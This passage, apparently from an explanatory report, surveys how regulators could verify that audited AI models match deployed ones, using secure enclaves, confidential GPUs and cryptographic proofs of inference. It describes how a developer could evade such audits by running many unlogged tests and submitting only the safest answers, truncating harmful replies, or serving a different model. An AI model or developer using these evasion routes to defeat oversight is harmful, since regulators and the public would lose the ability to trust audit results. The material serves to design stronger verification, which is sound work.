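The regulator would no longer have to guess from writing style or token statistics whether customers get the tested model. A critic who got weapon instructions out of the chatbot would also have a signed transcript, which the developer couldn't dismiss as a forgery.

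Attested runs still leave some gaps. The statements identify the model only by its weights, so they should also include the system prompt and sampling settings. If the audit used a compressed copy, the regulator has to assume that the full model is just as safe. The developer might also put ten versions through the audit. Outsiders could count them if every result reached the log, but the developer controls the machine's power and network connection and could cut off a run before its result is logged. The enclave should therefore log each test before it begins, so that unfinished runs are visible.

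Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves on CPUs, without a GPU. They sent 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks to a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B. The prototype processed 1.84 tokens per second, about 100 times slower than the uncompressed model on a GPU, which processed 202.

The paper gives the extra cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but its prices show that this figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave ($2.61 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on the GPU). With the enclave, the price was $5.80, about 48 times the GPU's. At that price, 1,000 transcripts of 300 tokens each would cost only about $17 but would take 45 hours. A more serious problem was the enclave's limited memory, which restricted the prototype to small or compressed models.

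Everyone involved must also trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. The attestation covers the firmware and the enclave's software, so verifiers can reject a flawed version, but only once they know about the flaw. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several makers' hardware and letting each party choose which attestation to trust. This makes the result harder to fake but the weights and questions easier to steal, since breaking into one enclave is enough to leak them. Song adds that attestation ties the protocol to particular GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

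### Newer results on GPUs

Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version using GPUs with built-in protection might have an overhead as low as five times. Overheads measured in 2026 are far lower.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran two models on a single H100 with and without its confidential mode. The ordinary mode handled 12% to 21% more work, and at fixed request rates the confidential mode took 22% to 28% longer to produce the first token.

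*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a performance loss of only 1% to 3% on Nvidia's newer B200 with well-configured software. Standard software lost 30% to 40%, mostly because it sends the GPU many small instructions, each of which has to cross an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid also ran a model with 229 billion parameters across four and eight GPUs, whereas Schnabl and colleagues had listed the lack of multi-GPU support as a limit.

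Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, but they compared the two modes on the same machine and say that Nvidia reports similar results. Neither study tested whether the protection works. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long attestation takes, and Wang and colleagues had turned off Secure Boot, which guards against altered start-up software. Still, a developer with suitable GPUs no longer has a good reason to refuse an attested test on grounds of speed.

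### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

With a cryptographic proof of inference, the regulator doesn't have to trust a chip maker. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, then attaches to each answer a proof that those weights produced it from the given prompt. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing anything about the weights.

Checking a proof takes much less work than repeating the computation. The prover turns the computation into equations between polynomials, and a wrong step makes the two sides of an equation different. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. The verifier can therefore compare the two sides at a random point, and a false equation will almost certainly fail if there are many more than d points to choose from. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system with about 2^124 points.

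Cryptographic proofs of inference used to be slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B. The paper's method takes milliseconds, but it checks only the values along a path through the network.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a provable inference prototype that the company built with outside researchers. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team tested it on the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. One H100 processes about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check.

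Solberg's system takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Proving 1,000 transcripts of that length would take about 26 hours and cost $64. The table compares these systems with secure hardware, but the baselines differ, so the figures are only a rough guide.

| Method | Model tested | Extra time or computing | Chip makers to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
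| Enclave without a GPU (Schnabl and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B, compressed | About 100 times slower than a GPU | Amazon |
| Confidential H100 (Wang and colleagues) | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | Ordinary mode handles 12–21% more | Nvidia, Intel |
| Confidential B200s (Asad and Grunseid) | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | About 1.5–3% | Nvidia, Intel |
| FlashProve (Pogorelec) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 72–94 times per GPU | None |
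| Proof of the whole reply (Solberg) | Qwen2.5-32B and two Qwen3 models | 41–50 times | None |

The proofs also establish different things. By Solberg's account, FlashProve's default proof checks only one token, the most probable one after the given text. It doesn't check random sampling, and a truncated reply passes as a complete one. A developer could therefore keep a reply's polite opening and cut the weapon instructions that follow. Solberg's proof covers every token, the decision to stop, and the sampling from a given seed. But it isn't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights. A regulator that checked 1,000 transcripts per audit would reach that number after 20 audits.

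Both systems prove the output of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. In Solberg's tests, this version and the original had the same most probable token at 86.3% of positions in ordinary text. The proofs would apply to the model customers use only if the developer served them the whole-number version.

Song's FlashProve-Next avoids this by checking random samples of the ordinary computation. At its default settings, an answer can pass even if just under half of its tokens break the sampling rule. That is enough to catch a company that secretly runs a cheaper model, because the switch would affect most of the answer. But a developer could turn a harmful answer into a refusal by changing only a few words at the start. Lowering the tolerated share of tokens to 10% would still allow this, and proofs would take about 6.6 times as much computation.

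*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single proof for an agent's whole transcript, including calls to tools that the provider runs.

### Runs outside the log

All these methods can show that a recorded run took place as described, but not that it was the only run. A log's guarantee doesn't cover runs that were never entered in it, as Seyedkazemi Ardebili says. Song's proofs show that a provider holds a valid record of a computation, and he assumes a dishonest provider may abandon proofs and try again. The developer could produce 5,000 attested and proven answers and submit only the 100 safest.

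An enclave could number its answers so that any omissions would be visible, but the developer has the weights and could copy them to another machine to generate answers outside the enclave's count. At the GPU speed and price that Schnabl and colleagues reported, generating 5,000 answers of 300 tokens each from an 8-billion-parameter model would take about two hours and cost less than $2.

The regulator doesn't need to know about other runs if a test uses secret requests and beacon-chosen seeds and an enclave runs each request once, because other runs can't affect the result. A complete record of runs matters when the claim is about what has already happened, for example that the developer ran no other tests, or that its chatbot never gave weapon instructions during three months of use. No method described here can prove such a claim, but three partial measures would make a false one harder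 to sustain.

**Logging customer traffic.** The developer could send every customer's request through one gateway that logs the answer before releasing it and gives the customer a signed receipt. Customers could later check that their conversations are in the log. If the developer leaves out a share f of the conversations, and k randomly chosen customers check, the chance that at least one finds an omission is

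1 − (1 − f)^k

With 300 random checks, the chance of finding at least one omission is 95% if the developer omits 1% of conversations, but only 26% if it omits 0.1%. A developer that omits only failures may therefore escape random checks, though a customer who received a dangerous answer has a good reason to check for that conversation. For agents, Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes a related proposal called Notarized Agents, in which the outside services that an agent contacts sign receipts for its calls. The agent's operator can't secretly omit a call that one of these services has recorded. Neither kind of receipt covers private tests run entirely on the developer's computers.

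**Accounting for computing power.** An inspector could compare the work the developer's chips did with the work recorded in its logs. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) lists recomputation and analog sensors among the topics at a meeting on verifying AI development. This accounting is better suited to finding a large hidden training run than a few thousand hidden answers. If a company generates 10 billion tokens a day and the inspector can account for 99% of them, the other 100 million would be enough to produce those 5,000 answers more than 60 times over.

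**Random draws from production logs.** The regulator could record the log's root and number of entries, then have a beacon pick which entries the developer must reveal. The court-ordered sample of ChatGPT conversations was similar, except that OpenAI drew it. If the regulator reads 3,000 random answers and finds no failures, its 95% ceiling on the failure rate among logged answers is 0.1%. If up to 1% of all answers might be missing from the log, and all of them might be failures, the ceiling for all answers rises to about 1.1%. Reading more entries can't bring that ceiling below 1%, so at that point the regulator would do better to look for missing entries.

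The developer would have to remove personal details first, and the log should record each removal, because a redaction could also hide a harmful answer. Auditors can miss serious problems even in complete transcripts.
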